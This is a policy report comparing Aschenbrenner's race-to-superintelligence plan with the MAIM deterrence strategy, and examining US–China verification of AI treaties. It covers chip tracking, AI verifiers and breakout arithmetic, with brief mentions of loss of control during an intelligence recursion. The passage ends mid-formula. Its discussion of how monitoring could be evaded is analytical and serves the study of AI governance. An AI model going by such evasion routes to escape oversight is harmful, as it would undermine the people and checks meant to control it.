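# Deterrence or verified treaty: Aschenbrenner, the authors of "Superintelligence Strategy", and inspection of American AI

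## What are the two strategies, and what could inspectors look at?

The United States and China lead the world in advanced AI, and each fears what the other might do with it. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi made talks on AI safety one of the main results of their Beijing summit, which made it a practical question whether the two countries could agree on limits and check that both kept them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes those talks as vulnerable to suspicion over intent, access and verification. Much of the American side of the argument goes back to two texts that start from nearly the same premises but reach very different conclusions.

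Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays, in June 2024. He was writing for AI people in San Francisco, who in his view ignored national security, and for a US government that had barely begun to pay attention to AI. He mainly argues that the United States must reach superintelligence first and with a comfortable lead. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that cheated could too easily race ahead, and he expects a government-led effort, the Project, to win the race. Washington would offer China a deal only once American victory was clear. China would get noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting nonproliferation and safety rules.

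In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that that plan would provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. When the paper came out in March, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Wang ran the data company Scale AI; and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Their main claim is that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, that this threat already restrains both powers, and that transparency and inspection can make the standoff safer. Like Aschenbrenner, they distrust a treaty that nobody can verify.

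### Superintelligence and the intelligence recursion

Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks and colleagues, treats superintelligence as a matter for the national-security state. They all think it may come soon and expect it to give its owner decisive military power. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aschenbrenner compares its military effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and could even let its owner find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call the end result, one state's complete dominance over all others, a strategic monopoly.

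These are arguments from analogy, and nobody knows whether the analogy holds. But a government that believes them will see a rival's data center as a threat even if the analogy is wrong.

Both sides worry about AI that does AI research as a route to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully automated version an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. In their example, developers build one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, then copy it 10,000 times. That would equal the labor of a million top researchers working around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that progress would be a million times faster, but they point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. These numbers are illustrative, and the tenfold figure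 leaves plenty of room for delays when experiments have to wait for chips.

If the loop keeps accelerating, it becomes an "intelligence explosion". Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default outcome if the loop runs at full speed. Aschenbrenner also takes the danger seriously, and wants the United States to have a long enough lead that it could pause for, say, six months during the explosion to work on safety.

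Ten thousand automated researchers are copies of a model running on chips. An inspector standing outside would have trouble telling a data center that runs them from one that answers customers' questions.

### What shows from outside and what does not

AI needs algorithms, data and computing hardware, but only the hardware is physical and can be counted. Harack, Trager and colleagues build their whole scheme on this point in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The hardware is also bulky. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues take "large-scale" use to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months, and Aschenbrenner expects the largest future clusters to need 100 gigawatts of electricity. Few companies can make the chips, so a state can track them from factory to data center, much as inspectors track enriched uranium.

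Algorithms, model weights and the purpose of a computation are harder to inspect. A person can carry an algorithm in their head, and Aschenbrenner reckons that the essential recipe for a frontier model could be explained in a one-hour call. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, are stored in a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original or changing the number of chips. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, expect military AI to look just like civilian AI from outside, with any difference that reveals its purpose hidden in the code.

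Even the hardware may be harder to spot than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centers. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can spread one training run over many small sites and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Hendrycks and colleagues' confidence fits today's giant campuses, but a lasting treaty would also have to work under the conditions Harack and colleagues describe.

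### Five levels of scrutiny

Researchers have sorted the available methods in several ways. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), distinguish methods that need little or no access, methods that need the suspected state's approval, and methods that rest on rules for advanced hardware. The five levels below are this report's own way of comparing the two strategies, and neither strategy's text uses them. They run from what a state cannot prevent to what it would be most reluctant to allow.

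Level 1 is watching from outside, without the host's consent, through satellites, intercepted communications, hacking and human sources. A rival learns where the big sites are, how fast they grow and roughly how much power they can draw. A good spy learns far more. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give a spy access to most AI companies. The host's possible loss has no upper limit, because a spy has no reason to collect only what bears on compliance and may steal the model weights. But Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and espionage could give reliable, continuing knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centers.

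At level 2 the host declares its sites and chips, gives notice of large training runs, and reports safety test results and accidents. A rival learns what the host chooses to tell it, plus whatever it can infer from the gaps. The risk to secrets is small, though an honest list reveals industrial capacity and an incident report may expose a weakness. The main problem is that the host can lie. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers writing for the United Nations note that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Declarations still give everyone else something definite to check. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, first confirming that declared computing was what the host said it was, then confirming that there was no undeclared computing.

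Level 3 adds chip counts, chip location and remote sensors. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), propose matching each chip's unique identifier against an inventory and then comparing a site's expected and actual power draw. If a site declares 10,000 chips that use about a kilowatt each, its meter should read roughly 10 megawatts plus cooling. If it steadily reads 15 megawatts plus cooling, the site would need to explain the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues would add tamper-evident cameras and chips that work out their position from signal delays. This method locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country.

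Baker and colleagues go further and propose devices that tap the traffic between chips and check it against the declared work. A rival at level 3 learns how much computing power the host has, where it is and how busy it is. A military planner could also use this information as a confirmed list of targets. The host must also let someone install equipment next to its most valuable machines, and a rigged sensor could be used to spy on them.

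Level 4 lets the other side check what the chips are doing, under rules that shield everything else. One form is the managed visit, in which human inspectors follow an agreed route and see agreed things. They will still notice the cooling, the network layout and the guards, and they could leak what they see or simply remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest an AI verifier, which would read code and commands on site and might report only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

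Harack and colleagues describe machinery that could serve the same end:

1. While the host's chips run, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that pin down what the data was without disclosing it.
2. The host later brings the real code and weights to a neutral data center that both states have built and guard together.
3. The commitments prove that these are the files that actually ran.
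4. The rival's tests, which can stay secret too, run on the files there, and only the results leave the building.

The results would answer narrow questions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples: whether the model running on certain chips is one that passed agreed tests, and whether a training run uses the agreed code and data. If all goes well, the rival learns only the yes-or-no answer to each question. But the verifier has to see everything, so a rival that has secretly corrupted it may learn everything too.

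Level 5 is open access to laboratories, code, weights and staff. It would give a rival the best chance of recognizing a hidden recursion. It would also reveal what Hendrycks and colleagues list as the core secrets of the field, the weights and the research ideas, and so give away any lead the host had. Aschenbrenner fears losing the same lead through theft, because China could use a stolen copy of an automated researcher to start its own intelligence explosion. Access to staff is the part that can be limited. Baker and colleagues would use interviews and narrowly scoped whistleblower programs, and an interview confined to a few agreed questions belongs nearer to level 4, although the person answering also knows the research ideas and could disclose them.

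### Why seeing more can make a deal harder

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree not to arm, even though they would save money and could prove they weren't arming by letting the other side inspect them. They argue that inspection good enough to expose cheating may also expose information that would help an attacker or a competitor.

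In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches. Write τ for the chance of catching an attempt in a given period, λ for the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k for its cost. G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. Fear of losing the reward deters cheating when

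δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The faster a state can arm and the more decisive the new weapon, the larger τ has to be, and both texts describe superintelligence as about as decisive as a weapon could be. Inspection therefore has a minimum level. It also has a maximum, because past some degree of openness the watching state does better by exploiting what it has seen than by keeping the deal. Where spying alone cannot reach the minimum, a deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

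If inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreements fail in the model because inspection also reveals other information.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had concealed those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the failed attempts to limit air and ground forces between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The interwar powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could watch being built, so no country had to admit inspectors. These three sets of cases can show that the trade-off is real and sometimes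 decisive, but not how often it outweighed domestic politics or hostility.

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets depends on what else an inspection would expose. At a missile plant, an inspector can measure one missile while the host covers the one next to it. AI seems harder to inspect because the files in a data center that would prove compliance are also the ones worth stealing. Vaynman and Volpe, who studied 24 military technologies, place AI in a "dead zone" where states can't tell violations from civilian use and can't tolerate the inspections needed to find out.

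Harack and colleagues are equally pessimistic about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, but think states could verify rules on data-center computing within a few years of serious effort. The disagreement is mostly about whether machines can do the inspecting. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off where civilian firms with no security role own the sites. American AI companies partly fit that description today, but the Project would not.

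Coe and Vaynman themselves suggest solving this problem with a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complied. Hendrycks and colleagues cite them when proposing an AI verifier, which is software that would fill this role. The verifier has the same weaknesses as other third parties, since one side may doubt its impartiality and the other may break into it.

The technology that would best protect the host's secrets also does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until much more research is done, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs could start fairly soon. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper from November, Sabrina Shih, Song Yuxin and colleagues (2026) still call for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

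## Why does Aschenbrenner expect a treaty to fail?

Aschenbrenner makes his case against a treaty in one paragraph and a long note of *Situational Awareness*. His case is narrower than the word "fanciful" suggests. He first argues that a government will accept limits on AI for safety's sake only if it believes that AI is about to become enormously powerful. But a government that believes this will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake, so Washington and Beijing would start to seek that dominance at about the same time as they started to want a treaty.

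A small lead could also be decisive. He thinks that in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, and a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Each side would therefore be tempted to break out of the treaty and would know that the other was too. Even a government that preferred to keep the treaty might cheat for fear of coming second.

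He limits this claim to a tight race in the early phase around superintelligence. He thinks a deal could hold later, on different terms.

### Why cheating mattered less in the 1980s

In Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Aschenbrenner says that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because nobody could gain much by cheating. He describes a cut from roughly 60,000 warheads to 10,000. If one side then secretly built up to 20,000, the other could still destroy it, and a rogue state with a single warhead would still be far outgunned. But under a treaty that set the number at zero, the first state to build a bomb would upset the balance of power.

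Aschenbrenner argues that rapid technological change is destabilizing in the same way as small arsenals. European states had disarmed after the First World War, he says, so Germany could run a crash program and have a modern air force before the others did. In his written note, he also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the great powers' battleships, as a case where disarmament reduced stability.

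The naval example is weaker than he suggests. Japan left that treaty openly, with two years' notice, so its exit was not breakout in his sense. Spies could also watch battleships being built, as Coe and Vaynman point out. Still, a treaty on superintelligence would look a lot like the zero-warhead case, because nobody has superintelligence yet and the first to get it might win outright.

### What a hidden sprint would gain

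The longer a country cheats on a treaty, the further ahead it gets. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Aschenbrenner's, that two countries agree to keep to the normal pace of AI progress, and one secretly starts an intelligence recursion that runs ten times as fast. After three months, the cheater has made 30 months of progress and the honest country three, a lead of 27 months. After one week, the lead is nine weeks.

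Those results are close to the two leads Aschenbrenner contrasts. He thinks a two-year lead would give the leader time to deal with the dangers, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. A cheater who went undetected for three months would therefore gain the comfortable lead he wants for the United States, and one undetected week would produce the neck-and-neck race he fears. He also told Patel that a side that got three months ahead would win, and by that standard a cheater would need only about ten undetected days.

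If the secret program runs *s* times as fast as the rival's, then after a time *t* it is (*s* − 1)*t* ahead. A lead of length *L* takes *L*/(*s* − 1) to build:

| Speed-up | Time to gain a three-month lead | Time to gain a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 10 days | 12 weeks |
| 100 times | 1 day | 1 week |

The other side has to detect the cheating and respond within that time. Inspectors who visit twice a year would be nearly useless at a tenfold speed-up. Sensors that report continuously could raise an alarm within days, so the breakout argument is much stronger against slow inspection than against continuous monitoring. The table also somewhat overstates the cheater's advantage, because a recursion would not reach full speed on its first day and a research lead would still have to be turned into a weapon.

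Even continuous monitoring could miss cheating if it tracked only buildings and power use. In a note to *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner expects the chips that serve customers to far outnumber those that train models. He also expects overwhelming pressure to turn the customer-serving chips over to automated researchers during an intelligence explosion. A cheater could do that without constructing new buildings, and power use might barely change. Only level 4 checks on what the chips were doing would catch it, and the technology for those checks isn't ready.

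A warning also helps only if countries act on it. Patel recalled the historian Richard Rhodes arguing that six months' warning of a nuclear breakout would be enough for the world to agree on an invasion. For AI, six months is far too long. But Patel suggested that AI might be easier to police than warheads, since satellites can see data centers, outsiders can estimate the power they draw, and a cruise missile can hit them. Aschenbrenner did not dispute this, but replied that such vulnerable sites would give the side that was behind a huge incentive to strike first. That is a serious worry, but it has little to do with hidden cheating.

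### Win first, then make an offer

His alternative to a treaty starts with a government-led AI effort he calls the Project. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, because it will not leave a startup in command of the most powerful weapon ever made. It need not nationalize the labs outright. He imagines the leading labs "voluntarily" merging and forming a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

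Close allies would join on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret pact, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else unless both agreed. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO countries would bring their industry.

The coalition could then use part of its lead for safety, for example by giving a large share of its chips to safety research during the intelligence explosion. Washington would make its offer to China once both sides could see that the United States would win. Aschenbrenner added a limit on China's computing power when he spoke to Patel, set as a ratio and "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever".

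The wider regime would follow three nuclear precedents: Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, which shared civilian nuclear technology; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. The United States would share the peaceful benefits with these countries and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

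Aschenbrenner therefore puts verification after the race has been won. By his own logic, arms control would be stable then, because a cheater who starts years behind is in the same position as the rogue state with one warhead.

### How much inspection could he accept?

Aschenbrenner names no level of foreign inspection of American sites in his chapters on China and the Project, so any answer is an inference.

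Aschenbrenner seems to leave almost no room for inspection during the race. *Lock Down the Labs* calls for data centers with no connection to outside networks and with physical security equal to that of the most secure military bases. He wants the same for the clusters that serve customers. Researchers would work in SCIFs, the sealed facilities where governments handle highly classified material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes SCIFs as having thick concrete walls, armed guards, and zones where staff may not wear even a fitness tracker. The same article adds that an AI Manhattan Project would probably need more security than most SCIFs have.

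No Chinese inspector would pass the vetting for such a site. A Chinese sensor next to the chips would conflict with Aschenbrenner's demand for extreme scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain. That leaves level 1, which Washington cannot prevent, and perhaps a few declarations at level 2.

A treaty would be more feasible after an American victory, but probably only China would be inspected. The ratio Aschenbrenner described to Patel limits what China may have. The NPT is also unequal, since it requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection but does not require this of the five recognized nuclear powers. "Opposing AIs" might mean that each side's AI would check the other's sites, which would bring something like level 4 to American soil, but the remark is too vague to be sure.

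Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's premises could be more open to inspection than he is. He fears theft by foreigners near the machines, and an AI verifier that leaked nothing would remove much of that fear. He also calls for advances in confidential computing, hardware that protects data while chips process it, which would help with verification as well as security.

This reading rests on what Aschenbrenner wrote and said in June 2024. He has since become an investor. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by 2030, but Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports that a letter from this November puts it in 2028. If he is right, Washington has less time to build a long lead, and researchers have less time to build a verifier.

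### Would China wait?

Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the "Monopoly Strategy", in which one project tries to secure a strategic monopoly. They direct their criticism at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, but most of it also applies to Aschenbrenner's plan. They picture a compound in the American desert, filled with chips commandeered by the government and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find it, and an attack could disable it. They argue that China would not wait for the winner to give it orders or lose control of the AI.

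In his notes in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts a strong incentive to disable enemy clusters before the leader can build unbreakable defenses. He wants the government to protect the data centers, and he told Patel that it would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did over West Berlin. He called this a terrible option. He also thinks the United States should prepare its own version of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, for use against the Chinese project.

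The timing in his reply is a problem, because Washington would make its offer when American victory was clear, which is when China would have the most reason to attack. He hopes the offer would prevent a last-ditch strike. But China would then have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country about to become too strong for anyone to hold to it. When Patel raised the question of a credible promise, Aschenbrenner said only that AIs would help with enforcement.

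### Does the race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant Aschenbrenner's premises and use them to argue against him. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project. Losing control of such a system would be a catastrophe for the country that built it, and the few people in command of it could overpower their own democracy. Better security would not solve the problem of attack, because a China that can't steal the research has more reason to bomb the project.

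They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs (interpreting the printed table to match their text), both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

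If *p* is the chance that the other side complies, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite bad verification could keep the peace.

Nearly everything here depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff is *T*, the required confidence is 1/(11 − *T*). At *T* = 9 each side must be 50% confident that the other is complying, and at *T* = 10 it must be certain. Above 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly the world Aschenbrenner describes. He also takes war, loss of control and the abuse of power seriously, but he thinks a long lead and American institutions can keep them in check. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their low payoff for racing alone is an assumption. One of their own examples supports Aschenbrenner. In it, the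 United States would rationally go ahead if it saw a 10% risk of losing control and a 20% chance that China would build superintelligence if the United States held back.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is more convincing about secrecy. If an American project would be too big to hide from China, a Chinese project of the same size would be too big to hide as well. The paper argues that such a project would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centers, though it concedes that training spread over many sites, or more efficient algorithms, could change that. The argument is stronger for a secret data center than for secret use of chips that everyone already knows about.

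### His forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up far better than his political ones. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that credits him with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defense budget and Chinese spying on AI companies. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and Washington had loosened its export controls. His deadline for the Project runs to 2028, so he could still be right.

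The government has found other ways to get involved. In July it lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's advanced models after the company added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). That looks like regulation of a private firm. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives a reason to expect more of the same, which is that governments depend on electricity, steel and computing for their military power but mostly just buy them. Aschenbrenner could answer that a Boeing-style contract would count as the Project, but then almost any heavy federal role would count, and the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. The merger, the secure site and the trillions of dollars in his forecast are better tests of it.

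Another critic, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects that his forecast is a performance, and that describing AI as a national struggle makes the dangerous race more likely. The commission did propose its Manhattan Project within months of his essays. But two and a half years later Washington still has no such project, so any such effect has been limited.

The lead he was counting on looks doubtful too. Zimmermann describes the Chinese lab Moonshot as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Security also remains poor. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) recounts how a startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. A government project would have some of the same problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centers built from today's supply chain could contain hidden Chinese sabotage tools,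 and that moving that supply chain to the United States would take years.

Aschenbrenner's position is awkward because he expects a treaty to fail in a tight race, but in a tight race the United States also has no victory to bargain from. Washington opened its talks with Beijing in May without such a victory.

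## How does the threat of sabotage lead to inspection under MAIM?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that either country could win in the way Aschenbrenner hopes, because its rival would sabotage the project first. If the United States started an intelligence recursion, China would face either an opponent that could dominate it or, if the United States lost control, the same danger as everyone else. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the project to work, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which neither country makes a bid for dominance because each expects the other to disable it.

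The argument depends on big AI projects being easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can yet defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical attack, with wider hostilities at the top. It describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. A country can back down at each rung, but only if both sides interpret the ladder the same way, so the paper proposes that each government state beforehand what it would respond to. It also proposes that both countries build large data centers away from cities and agree not to fortify them.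 The model for the agreement not to fortify is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their own defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

The name MAIM is a play on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it afterward. But MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Preemption requires a country to judge from outside what a rival's project will become, which is much harder than noticing that it has been attacked.

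### Where inspection comes in

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would pause once AI showed some dangerous ability such as hacking. They argue that militaries want those abilities, and that without verification a treaty would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They say MAIM needs no lengthy treaty talks, because both governments only have to recognize that their projects are vulnerable.

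Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspection because they think a standoff based on spying alone is dangerous, since a frightened government might attack a data center that was only running a chatbot. The country that owns the data center would want to prevent that, so the threat of sabotage gives its rival "leverage to demand transparency measures", including inspection. A government with nothing to hide has a reason to accept, because refusing would make it look more suspicious and increase the risk of sabotage. They compare these measures to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another to check for hidden missile deployments.

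Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They argue that governments won't hurry to build a verification system without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. The threat would also help enforce an agreement, because each side could disable a project that broke the rules.

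Hendrycks and colleagues name four tools for keeping the standoff stable, which fit into a small table:

| | One country acting alone | Both countries acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about a project | Spying | Verification |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

"Superintelligence Strategy" mentions joint off-switches but doesn't explain how one would work. Presumably either government, or both together, could use one to halt a project without attacking it.

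"Superintelligence Strategy" favors eventually ending the standoff. If relations improved, the powers could allow a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with an agreement on sharing the benefits and a low tolerance for risk. The paper cites the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

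### How much inspection could they accept?

Much of the monitoring equipment proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" is for catching smugglers. Hendrycks and colleagues want licenses for chip sales, cameras in data centers, and chips that report their location, so that terrorists and small pariah states can't acquire large numbers of chips. American officials would use these tools to check, for example, that a buyer in Singapore had not passed its chips on. China would keep track of its own chips, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own uranium, so none of these measures requires Chinese inspectors in the United States.

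The same equipment could serve both purposes, though. Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks and AI-assisted inspection of data centers among the measures states could use with each other. A defender of MAIM went a little further in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggesting that states might agree to show how much computing power they have, where it is and what it is doing. The amount and location belong to level 3, and what the chips are doing belongs to level 4.

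Levels 3 and 4 are therefore a reasonable estimate of what Hendrycks and colleagues could accept, and each side would inspect the other. At level 4 they prefer AI verifiers to human inspectors, who might leak secrets. Their comparison of policies by strictness also supports this estimate, because they recommend the middle option throughout, and their historical examples of it are the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, both of which send inspectors.

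MAIM also reduces some of the usual drawbacks of inspection. For example, a chip count would give a rival a list of targets, but that does less harm under MAIM because each side is supposed to be able to hit the other's projects anyway.

The advice on security has a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect AI companies against well-financed terrorists and ideological insiders, but they think keeping out the strongest states is implausible. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. If Chinese spies can already see much of the companies' work, inspectors would reveal fewer new secrets.

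Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, says that people who favor MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals see more and would make cyberattacks more effective, so a crisis would be less likely to end in physical attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which projects become so resistant to hacking that only the threat of missiles is left. The reasoning is sound, but it would be hard to persuade Washington, because the government would be deliberately leaving its most valuable technology open to theft by its main rival.

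Hendrycks and colleagues set no explicit limit on what Washington should allow. Level 5 seems too much for them, because it would expose the secrets they most want to protect. Yet the future they hope for might require something close to Level 5. Foreign supervisors could hardly oversee a recursion without following the research, and a joint off-switch might let Beijing halt American machines. Washington would have to concede more for either arrangement than for a visit from an AI verifier.

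### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China can't watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, not realize they are for an ordinary cloud service, and attack by mistake. It might also miss a real breakthrough, because chips and buildings reveal little about new algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised.

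False alarms would be common even if the spies were good. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten out of 1,000 large computing projects are hidden recursions. Spies recognize nine of the ten but also mistake 5% of the innocent projects for recursions, so about 50 of their nearly 60 alarms are false. If inspections cut that 5% to 0.5%, only about five false alarms remain. This benefits an innocent country at least as much as the country that suspects it, which is the best reason for the innocent country to let inspectors in.

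Arnold also points out that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its research. Spying is easier for China, because American labs have poor security and operate in an open society, while Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate. Washington would therefore learn more from mutual inspection than Beijing would, which gives the United States a reason to accept it but gives China less reason to agree.

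Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but their reply doesn't improve visibility. Inspection would be a stronger answer, particularly by an AI verifier, which would give the other side nothing to steal. Arnold objected that no such verifier existed.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

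Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI lacks most of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a country can advance without taking an obviously forbidden step. Each superpower could also be confident of striking back, whereas nobody knows whether sabotage would stop an AI project for long.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether a country's forces survive a first strike. Nor does it matter whether the victim can tell who sabotaged its project, because the expectation of sabotage is the deterrent. This answers those two objections, but not the ones about visibility and reliability, which matter even more for preemption than for retaliation. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's post conceded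 that both problems make MAIM less stable than MAD and that governments would eventually have to deal with them.

Hendrycks and Khoja do better on red lines. They name a recursion as one activity that would justify sabotage, and they argue that a red line can deter without being precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested exactly where that line is. But Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American warning from 2018 as a reason to doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American data center. The warning may well show that vague red lines work, but it would also deter the attack that MAIM needs China to threaten.

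Governments must also believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that they would, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that analysts in both countries were already alert to the stakes. There is now more evidence of this. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned this November that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Days later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guardrails". However, the journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than official policy.

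In a review, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it is plausible.

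### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM in an early paper for the research organization RAND, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the country trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defense. That may be a good moral answer, but it is less reassuring about escalation, since the country under attack would probably see itself as the victim.

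The RAND analysts also doubted that the threat would work. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is roughly what sabotage would have cost it anyway. It may as well try. In symbols, let *G* be the gain from success, *C* the cost of trying (including any fighting that follows), and *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project. Trying pays when

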